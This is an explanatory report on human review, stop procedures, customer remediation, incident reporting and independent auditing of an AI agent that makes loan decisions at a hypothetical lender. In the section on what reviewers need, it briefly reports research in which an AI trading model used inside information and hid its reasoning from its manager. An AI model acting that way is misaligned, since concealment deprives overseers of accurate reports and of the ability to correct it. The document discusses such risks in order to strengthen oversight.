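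The lender can keep costs down by concentrating on material decisions, those that grant or refuse credit, move money or are hard to reverse. It should test the complete routes that lead to those decisions and ignore combinations that never occur. Software can calculate the workflow measures for every such case because the audit trail already links the steps by case number. Staff need to trace only a sample.

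The dependency map shows which components to include in whole-workflow monitoring. A component should be included if it can affect a material decision, even indirectly, however minor its own task seems. For example, a tool that drafts internal memos can be left out until someone lets it write to the customer record that the default model reads.

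## Human review, stopping the system and putting harm right

The lender's monitoring can flag a doubtful refusal or a sudden change in referrals, but a person still has to decide what to do about it. How much she can do depends on when she becomes involved, and the lender involves people in three ways:

| Form of review | What the person does | Where the lender uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
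| Approval before each action | Agrees before anything takes effect | Loans over $15,000 | She may approve out of habit |
| Review of selected cases | Reads some decisions, before or after they take effect | Borderline applications, a reviewer model's flags and random samples | Nobody reads the rest |
| Supervision by limits | Sets what the agent may do, watches the signals and intervenes | The 8,800 applications a month that nobody reads | She may notice too late |

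Approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse. Supervision by limits suits frequent actions that the lender can correct cheaply.

Human review of selected cases depends on how those cases are chosen. The UK insurance broker Reassured uses AI to audit all of its two million monthly calls, up from 12%, and the system flags issues for people to review, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. If it flagged 1% of calls and each took ten minutes to check, staff would need about 3,300 hours a month. Nobody would listen to the other 1.98 million calls, so staff would also need to check a random sample of them.

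### What a reviewer needs

National Law Review reports that the FCA's examples of good practice include keeping human oversight meaningful instead of treating it as a box-ticking exercise. A firm can ask, as the OCC does, whether its reviewers have the information, competence, time and authority to disagree. Reviewers also need a usable alternative to approval.

The lender's reviewer needs to see the payslips and the credit file as well as the agent's summary. A summary can mislead by accident, for example by omitting a bonus, and possibly deliberately. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, has cited research in which an AI model acting as a trader in a simulation used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*). A reviewer who reads only what the agent wrote could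 not detect that kind of concealment.

A reviewer is competent if she could have decided the application herself, and she has authority if she can refuse it without asking the manager whose lending target depends on the decision.

Designers of a review screen can easily forget how much work the reviewer faces after rejecting the agent's proposal. Suppose approving takes one click, while rejecting means processing the application by hand for 30 minutes. A reviewer with 40 files to finish will approve most doubtful cases. The lender could let her send the file to a colleague whose job is to rework it, and leave that time out of her own targets.

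### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

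Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

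Other research is more favourable to human review. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last group all civil servants. Participants saw advice that conflicted with clear evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. This suggests that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to advice.

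*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions at a US child-welfare hotline, where a fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the families. The lender's reviewers would lack comparable information about their cases if they saw only a summary.

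None of these studies involved people approving an AI agent's requests. The best-known figures come from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks permission before it edits files or runs most commands, and users approve 93% of these requests, according to *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent, rather than stopped paying attention. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, however, so a bank shouldn't assume that its staff could safely supervise an agent handling loans in the same way.

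### Twelve minutes or two

Reviewing the lender's 1,200 monthly referrals takes 240 hours at 12 minutes each, the work of one and a half full-time employees, and 40 hours at two minutes each.

In 12 minutes, a reviewer can open the payslips, work out the income herself and compare it with the agent's figure. If she has only two minutes to read the summary and click, she is checking only whether it sounds reasonable. That is a much weaker control, but the lender's records would show 1,200 human approvals either way.

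This can happen without anyone deciding it. If referrals rise to 1,500 and the lender still has 240 hours, the average review time falls to 9.6 minutes. The 200 borderline cases from the referral band described earlier lower it to 8.5. If reviewers still spend 12 minutes on each file, 500 cases a month go unread, and the 30-day deadline for refusal notices approaches. The lender should set a minimum time per file in advance and decide how it will respond when the queue grows. It could hire staff or accept fewer applications. It could also narrow the triggers for review, but someone should approve that as a change to the control.

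### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The lender can measure how well its reviewers work by inserting files with known errors. Suppose it plants 60, and reviewers catch 45:

| Planted error | Files | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Loan terms that differ from the applicant's request | 20 | 19 |
| Two payslips that show different salaries | 20 | 17 |
| A one-off bonus that the agent's summary leaves out | 20 | 9 |
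| Total | 60 | 45 |

The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. If the agent makes 24 wrong proposals among a month's 1,200 referrals, reviewers would miss about six, although anywhere from four to nine would be consistent with the test. Reviewers missed more than half of the omitted bonuses, which is the most useful result and can't be seen in the overall rate. They probably aren't opening the payslips, so showing the payslip beside the summary might help more than a training course.

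The test needs correct files too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.

The lender should also spread out the planted files. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting sixty errors in one week would make reviewers unusually alert, so ten a month for six months would be a fairer test. The files should belong to invented applicants, and the booking tool must reject any that a reviewer approves.

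Without such a test, the lender can't interpret its override rate, which is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject. Suppose they reject 24 of 1,200, or 2%:

| | Good agent, attentive reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 120 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong proposals that get through | 6 | 96 |
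| Expected catches among 60 planted errors | 48 | 12 |

One of the lender's conditions for moving beyond its limited launch was that reviewers overturn less than 2% of the system's proposals. Inattentive reviewers would help it meet that condition by missing errors, so the lender should also require reviewers to catch a minimum share of faulty proposals.

### From the alarm to the restart

Suppose a large employer redesigns its payslips and the document model starts reading take-home pay as gross pay. The employer's staff now appear to earn less than they do, so the lender refuses more of their loan applications because their debts look too high for their income. Lending operations receives an alert, but nobody yet knows the cause.

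**Who may stop it.** The lender should have settled this in writing. It should be easier to stop the system than to restart it:

| Person | May stop | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on duty, at any hour | Bookings and refusal letters | Nothing |
| Engineer on call | Any single tool | That tool, after a test, if no customer was affected |
| Risk function | The whole system, without asking operations | Nothing alone |
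| Head of lending operations | The whole system | The whole system, with the risk function's agreement |

**Withdrawing permissions.** The supervisor should disable the agent's access to the booking and letter tools. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because it may miss the instruction. She should also cancel every unused pass from the rules service, since each pass stays valid for 24 hours.

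Repairs should wait until the system can do no more harm. Knight Capital's staff tried to fix their software while it was still trading. According to the SEC, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and this set off the old function on those servers too.

**Queued transactions.** When the system is stopped, some loans and letters will be waiting and others will be half finished, such as a loan that the tool has booked without sending the agreement. Staff should list these and release or cancel each one. Every request needs a unique number that the booking tool will accept only once, or the restart could pay some borrowers twice.

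If the system is stopped, the fallback is to process applications by hand. At 30 minutes each, a day's 333 applications would take 21 people working eight-hour days. The lender won't have 21 spare underwriters, so it should start with the applications closest to the 30-day limit. Once staff trace the fault to one payslip layout, they can send only the applications with that layout to people. If there are 15 a day, one employee can handle them.

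A firm may also need its fallback when it has done nothing wrong. The Brussels Times, reporting on a speech by Lagarde, describes how a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access in June 2026, abruptly cutting off European users. Access to the general-use model took weeks to return. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options and to understand how far they rely on a single model.

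To preserve evidence, engineers should copy the logs, the queue and the settings on every server before they change anything. They should also suspend routine deletion, because the lender normally discards its duplicate traces after 30 days.

**Finding every affected customer.** The alert identifies a bad day, but the fault may have begun earlier. Staff should search the audit trail for the first payslip in the new layout and examine every application since. Suppose the layout appeared 20 days ago in 300 applications. The lender approved 90, refused 180, and 30 applicants gave up after repeated requests for documents. Staff enter the correct incomes and run the 180 refusals again:

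| Group | People | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Should have received a loan | 110 | An offer on the original terms, and compensation for any loss |
| Correctly refused for default risk, but the letter also blamed their debts | 70 | A corrected letter |
| Gave up | 30 | An invitation to resume |

A search for wrong refusals alone would have missed 100 of these 210 people.

One wrongly rejected applicant may have borrowed $12,000 elsewhere at 20% interest instead of about 12%. Her payments would be about $46 a month higher, or roughly $1,660 over three years. If all 110 had done the same, compensation would cost about $183,000. Wrongly approved loans are harder to undo because the borrower has usually spent the money. The lender could reduce the payments and waive late fees, but it can't fairly demand the whole loan back at once because of its own mistake.

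Under Regulation B, an inadvertent error in a refusal notice is not a violation if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. The lender must still correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. Records of its tests and drills would help the lender show that it had those procedures.

Before an incident, the lender should write down the conditions for restarting the agent, since every day of manual work increases the pressure to declare the fault fixed. It could require that engineers can reproduce the fault on demand, that the corrected system passes the regression suite with the new payslips added, and that the list of affected customers is complete. Someone who did not build the correction should confirm all three. The agent could then resume with 5% of applications and a person approving each outcome, as in the limited launch.

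### Drills and the harm done by stopping

A stop button may not work if nobody has tested it, so the lender should practise stopping the agent in the test copy each quarter and on the live system once a year, at a quiet hour. The drill should include complications, such as an absent head of lending and a vendor who doesn't answer the phone. Staff should measure how long the agent keeps acting after the order to stop, and how long they take to list the customers affected by an invented fault. They should also process some applications by hand, because underwriters who only approve an agent's work may lose the skill.

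The value of stopping a system faster depends on the business. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The lender books about 133 loans a day, so stopping 45 minutes later would affect about four more loans. A fault that nobody noticed over a three-day weekend could affect 400. The lender should therefore spend more on detecting faults than on making the shutdown faster.

Stopping the system also does harm. A day's halt delays 333 applicants, and one of them may need the money to repair the car she drives to work. A single alarm that goes off by chance once in 80 days would stop lending four or five times a year when nothing was wrong. So most alarms should lead to a narrower step, such as sending one kind of case to a person, and only serious or unexplained faults should lead to a full stop.

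Stopping some systems can cause harm whatever the firm does next. If a bank shuts down an agent that screens payments for fraud, releasing all payments lets fraudulent ones through, and holding them all blocks legitimate ones such as rent. The bank has to decide in advance which payments to release, perhaps small ones to accounts the customer has paid before. Burges Salmon notes that the Bank of England has referred to the need for kill switches to protect markets from system-wide harm by autonomous agents. Such a switch would raise the same problem on a larger scale if many firms stopped at once.

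### Reporting failures and near misses

A near miss is a wrong action that something stopped before it did harm, such as a $15,001 loan that the booking tool blocked. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the regulator's position in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* on 19 October 2026. According to The Legal 500, the FCA will bring significant AI failures and near misses under the reporting rules that firms already follow for major incidents, and Rusu called near-miss reporting for agentic AI a regulatory priority.

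At the end of 2026, most UK firms report incidents under Principle 11, which requires them to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told, and under the more detailed provisions that accompany it (FCA's *Reporting operational incidents*). Payment firms have separate duties for major incidents. According to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), a single regime for the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England will replace these separate incident reports on 18 March 2027. Principle 11 will continue alongside it.

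TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules* explains that the new regime covers events that disrupt a firm's operations and, as a result, interrupt a service to customers or compromise customers' data. Firms do not have to report near misses. A firm should report an event if it reasonably believes the event poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, or a risk to the safety of the firm or others in the market, or to the stability and integrity of the financial system. It should report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that the event meets one of these thresholds.

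These definitions fit an outage better than a run of wrong decisions. If a UK bank had the payslip fault, its service would keep running, and 110 wrongful refusals that it could put right might not count as intolerable harm. The bank might still have to report the fault under Principle 11, and TLT advises firms to consider how they will handle near misses under the same principle. The speech shows what the FCA wants to hear about, but the new incident regime has no specific rule on AI near misses. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products in finance.

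Someone will also have to decide what "significant" means. The lender's checks block about ten actions a day, and a regulator would learn very little from 300 routine reports a month. A sensible test would be whether the action was stopped by the last available control or by luck, and how many people it would have affected.

### Should a person stay in every consequential decision?

People who want a human involved in every decision argue that applicants deserve to have someone consider their circumstances. A nurse who starts a better-paid job next week fails a rule based on last year's payslips, but a loan officer could see that the rule doesn't suit her. The officer can also be questioned afterwards. The child-welfare study is good evidence that people with their own information can catch a machine's mistakes.

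Many lenders could afford to have a person review every loan application, although cost is the usual objection. Reviewing all 10,000 applications a month for 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours. At $40 an hour, that is $80,000, or $20 for each loan the lender makes. A bank that screens millions of payments a day could not review every payment this way.

A better objection is that human review often doesn't work. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems, and proposes that institutions show their form of oversight works before relying on it. Banks have also long delegated decisions without approving each one. According to The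 Legal 500, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November 2026 that neither delegation nor the risk of misaligned agents was new. But a bank can't yet rely on an AI agent to recognise an absurd result, as it can with most employees.

The evidence favours Green's test over a universal rule. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse and cases that the coded rules don't fit, as long as tests with planted errors show that the reviewer catches mistakes. Every refused applicant should also be able to reach someone with the power to change the decision. If 5% of the lender's 6,000 refused applicants asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a month. Many people who were wrongly refused will never ask, so the lender still has to read a random sample of the other refusals.

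## Auditing the controls independently

An auditor has to find out whether the lender's coded rules, alerts, reviewers and stop procedure work. The people who run these controls believe they do, but Knight Capital's senior staff believed the same of theirs when they certified them. Klokner reports in *AI in the Audit Room* (2026) that most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. She adds that internal auditors often find errors only after the errors have reached the board, a regulator or the public.

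### Design first, then operation

The auditor first checks whether each control would meet the requirement if it worked as intended. If it would, she checks whether it worked throughout the period. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, makes this distinction between design and operation in its standard on controls over financial reporting. The standard doesn't cover lending decisions, but the same method suits them.

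The lender's original booking tool, for example, checked only that a pass existed for the application. It made this check every time and still booked a loan at 41.3%. An auditor who tested 1,000 bookings would have seen 1,000 successful checks. She could have found and reported the gap after ten minutes reading the tool's specification, without testing any bookings.

Common controls can fail a design test too. *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) describes controls that firms with agents are likely to have already, such as human approval before high-impact actions, activity logs and role-based access limits. None of these would have stopped the loan at 41.3%. It was too small to need approval, the log would only have recorded it, and the agent had permission to use the booking tool.

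How the auditor tests operation depends on the control. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that it hasn't changed and that the controls over changes, access and computer operations still work. This approach suits the rules service, where the auditor can run the boundary cases on all four servers and then establish that nobody has altered the rule since.

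A single sample for the whole audit period doesn't suit an agent that may change several times in that period. Suppose the vendor replaced the language model in May and again in September. If the auditor spreads a sample of 60 decisions evenly over the three versions, she tests 20 from each. Even if all 20 decisions from one version are correct, that version's error rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

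### The audit programme

The auditor first checks that the inventory is complete, because she can't audit an agent she doesn't know about. She should start with the model providers' bills, the vendors' invoices and the list of accounts that can reach the loan ledger, and look for each system in the inventory. If she only checks that each inventory entry matches a real system, she will miss every system that nobody entered. Suppose the inventory lists six agents and the bills show nine programs calling a language model. One of the other three might be a feature that a supplier added to software the lender already used. A law firm's article in National Law Review advises banks to include such embedded AI in their inventories.

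She then traces one decision from the payslip to the booked loan, using the method described earlier, to check that she understands the system before testing it on a larger scale. She should choose the case at random from the loan ledger, since the operations team would be tempted to offer her a tidy one. She also traces one refusal and one referral, because each takes a different route.

Next, she recomputes the results of the coded rules. She writes her own program from the policy document, because rerunning the lender's code would repeat any mistakes in it.

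To check access, she lists everyone who can change the 40% ceiling or the agent's instructions, and everyone who holds the booking tool's credentials. To check changes, she starts with those that appear on the servers and in the audit trail, then looks for an approval for each. If the trail contains 23 changes in a year and the file contains 20 approvals, three changes went live without approval. If she started from the approvals instead, she would find a change for each of the 20 and miss the three unapproved ones.

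To test the alerts, the auditor recalculates the signals from raw data. Suppose the daily count of referrals crossed its limits nine times in a year, but the system raised no alert for one crossing and staff did not respond to two of the other eight. She also reads what staff did about the remaining six. If someone closed an alert within a minute without recording a reason, she shouldn't count it as an investigation.

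The auditor tests the stop procedure at a quiet hour, after warning only the head of lending operations. The supervisor on duty should give the order to stop, because part of the test is whether he knows how. The auditor then watches the loan ledger for any loans booked after the order.

Finally, she examines exceptions to policy and cases where reviewers overrode the agent. Records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). But a missing record doesn't always mean that a control failed. *AI In Internal Audit And SOX*, by Riveron, a consultancy that sells audit services, distinguishes missing documentation from actual control failures, because staff may have done a review in a meeting without recording it.

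Suppose the auditor reads 60 overrides and six have no recorded reason. For five, the documents clearly contradict the agent's proposal, so the reviewer was right to override it but didn't record why. Nobody can justify the sixth. The auditor should report all six, but the sixth needs a different remedy from the other five.

### Sampling or full recomputation

Auditors have long relied on samples because reading the file for every decision would take too long. At 15 minutes per file, a sample of 60 takes 15 hours, while a month's 10,000 would take 2,500. But even if auditors find no failures in the sample, the failure rate for the month could still be as high as 4.9% (at 95% confidence), or about 490 of the 10,000 decisions.

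A program can recompute the debt-to-income rule for all 10,000 in minutes, once someone has spent a day or two writing and checking it. Suppose that in March the lender booked 31 loans above the 40% ceiling, and that the document model misread another 50 applicants' incomes:

| Fault in March | Random sample of 60 decisions | Recomputation of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 loans above 40% on the recorded figures | 17% chance of including at least one | Finds all 31 |
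| 50 misread incomes | 26% chance of including at least one, if the auditor opens the payslips | Finds none |
| A reviewer's poor judgment | A careful reader may notice it | Finds none |

Recomputation finds every breach that the recorded data can show. It also finds applicants whom the lender refused for a high ratio even though theirs was 40% or less. But if the document model recorded an income of $5,000 for someone who earns $4,600, the auditor's program will calculate the same 38% as the rules service and miss the breach.

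The auditor should also take the amount and term of each loan from the ledger, because the agent's log might contain the amount and term that passed the check instead of those the applicant got. To make sure her data is complete, she should confirm that it has the same number of loans as the ledger.

With recomputation, the auditor can spend her reading time on documents and judgments, and she can use data to choose some of the files. Suppose 400 applications record an income well above the salary paid into the applicant's bank account, and these include 40 of the 50 misread incomes. A sample of 60 from the 400 would contain six misread incomes on average, compared with 0.3 in a random sample of 60 from all the applications. She still needs some random files, for the same reasons as the staff who monitor the agent.

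### What professional guidance leaves open

Professional bodies for auditors have started to cover AI. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has an AI Auditing Framework and recently added tools to help auditors apply it, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026). ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has added guidance on auditing AI to the fifth edition of its IT audit framework and offers a library of AI controls. Its *Audit and Assurance Guidance for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* recommended the library but acknowledged that there was no single standard method for auditing AI.

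Work on agents is at an earlier stage. The description of the IIA's June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), says it is not too early for auditors to start thinking about agents, even if agents are not in their plans for the year. Many audit leaders also doubt that their profession covers AI well enough. In an IIA survey of senior audit leaders in Singapore, nearly three in four rated digital disruption and AI as a severe risk, but only about half thought internal audit covered it sufficiently, as Pathmanathan reports in *Companies need to govern AI risks as adoption outpaces oversight* (2026).

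An auditor still has to decide how many decisions to test from each version of an agent, how often to repeat a test whose result varies, and whether a fault that disappeared when the vendor changed the model counts as fixed. The OCC gives no numerical answer either. It says that consequential, highly autonomous or quickly changing uses may warrant more frequent or more substantive audits, according to an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on The Legal 500's website. How independent the testing should be may depend on how material the use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

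The lender's agent meets all the OCC's conditions for closer attention. A reasonable plan would be to recompute the coded rules every month, draw an extra sample after each new model and run the whole programme once a year.

### How independent is the evidence?

Internal auditors should report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers whose work they examine. Under the IIA's standards, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if she audits an activity she was responsible for within the past 12 months. Someone who set the agent's alerts last autumn as a member of the operations team, and has since moved to internal audit, therefore shouldn't audit those alerts this spring.

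Pressure on auditors may be growing. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC limited supervisory "lookbacks" and told examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Risk.net) reports that regulators and risk professionals worry that supervision could depend too heavily on internal auditors, and that business units may put more pressure on them as a result. The lender's 31 bad loans would hardly count as a material financial risk, so its internal auditor might be the only independent person who looks for them.

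**Vendors' assurance reports.** The lender can't inspect its vendor's servers in person, so it will probably receive a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the vendor's controls over security and sometimes over other areas such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

The auditor should check which months the report covers, whether it leaves out the company that supplies the language model, and which controls, if any, it assumes the customer operates. A clean security report is not evidence that the agent treats bonuses correctly. According to National Law Review, the OCC recognises that ordinary service agreements and information-security reviews may not be enough for AI, and it encourages banks to consider whether they have sufficient rights to monitor and test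 a vendor's system themselves.

The vendor also chooses and pays the accounting firm, which may sell advice as well. In August, for example, Deloitte expanded a range of services that combines AI advice with assurance and covers SOC reporting, according to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption* (2026). Selling both is common, and professional rules limit when accountants can examine their own work. The lender should still ask whether the firm that signed the report helped design the controls.

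**Auditors who use AI.** Loupe's *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (2026) reports that about 90% of internal audit functions use AI and 77% include assessments of AI in their audit plans. Most seem to use it for writing. Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026) reports a survey of just over 200 auditors in which 66% used generative AI to draft or summarise reports, 24% automated testing and sampling, and 8% used agents routinely. Optro sells audit software, so it has an interest in finding that auditors lag behind.

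If an auditor checks payslips with the same language model that the lender's agent uses, both may get the same wrong income, and she would record it as a match. She should test her tool on payslips that people have already read and keep its output with her working papers. A person should also review each result before it is used to support a conclusion. Similarly, the OCC prepared its own framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

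The engineers who built the lender's agent know best what can go wrong with it, so it makes sense for them to build the monitoring too, but they may repeat their own misunderstandings in it. If they thought gross pay was the right measure of income, their dashboard will use gross pay and report no errors. They could also raise an alert's threshold during a difficult week without telling anyone.

The auditor can test the dashboard rather than reject it. She can recalculate a month of its figures from the ledger and plant a known fault in the test copy to see whether the dashboard shows it. She should also check that nobody who builds the agent can change a threshold without the risk function's approval.

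### What US supervisors were asking in October 2026

In October 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were questioning large, mid-sized and smaller banks about their use of advanced AI. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carries the account, which Reuters based on unnamed sources. The agencies declined to comment. The questions centred on agents in areas such as cyber security, but most apply equally well to lending. An audit would give the lender evidence for its answers:

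| Subject | What supervisors were asking | Evidence from the lender's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | What limits do banks place on agents, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority? | Results of attempts to book a $15,001 loan without approval and to use a tool outside the inventory |
| Approval | How do banks monitor and approve agents' actions, and do people remain involved in key decisions? | The share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the records of overrides |
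| Tracking | Can banks clearly track and audit an agent's decisions? | Complete reconstructions of decisions that the auditor chose |
| Shutdown | How can banks shut down an autonomous system? | The time between the stop order and the agent's last action in an unannounced test |

The sources said supervisors were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. The OCC published its framework for examiners three weeks later. According to Crowell & Moring, a bank that departs from that framework does not by that fact alone give grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory criticism.

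American Banker's opinion column had predicted that examiners would ask such questions even though the April guidance left agents out. According to the column, they would ask each bank for its "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to force a change. An auditor's report that lists real faults and what the bank did about them would be a better answer than a policy document.

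### A specimen finding

Internal auditors commonly set out a finding in five parts. The lender's auditor might report the March loans like this:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Lending policy 4.2 forbids loans above 40% debt-to-income. The agent's purpose statement forbids it to book a loan on terms that the rules service has not approved. |
| Condition | From 12 to 21 March, the booking tool compared the applicant and amount with the pass but ignored the term and payment. The agent booked 112 loans on terms that differed from their passes, and 31 of these were above 40%. |
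| Cause | An engineer installed an urgent release that removed part of the check. The procedure for urgent releases does not require a second engineer. The daily comparison of loans with passes detected all 112 differences, but its alerts went only to an employee who had changed teams. |
| Consequence | The 31 borrowers owe monthly payments that the lender's policy treats as too high, on loans worth about $372,000. The other 81 loans were under the ceiling, but no working control had ensured this. |
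| Remedy | Within 14 days, the head of technology will require a second engineer for every release and add a loan with a changed term to the regression suite. Within 30 days, the head of lending operations will send the alerts to the supervisor on duty and a deputy, and offer the 31 borrowers the terms on their original passes. |

The cause is the hardest part to write well. If the auditor had written "human error", the lender would probably have sent the engineer on a course, and the next engineer's mistake would have gone live the same way. She needs to explain why one person's mistake was enough to disable the check, and why nobody acted on ten days of correct alerts.

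The managers are responsible for the fix, because an auditor who designed the new procedure would later have to audit her own work. But she shouldn't close the finding just because they say the fix is complete. Wells Fargo's managers believed they had corrected the bank's fee calculation, and found years later that they hadn't. The auditor should try to book a loan with a changed term in the test copy, then return after two months to check that someone acted on every alert.
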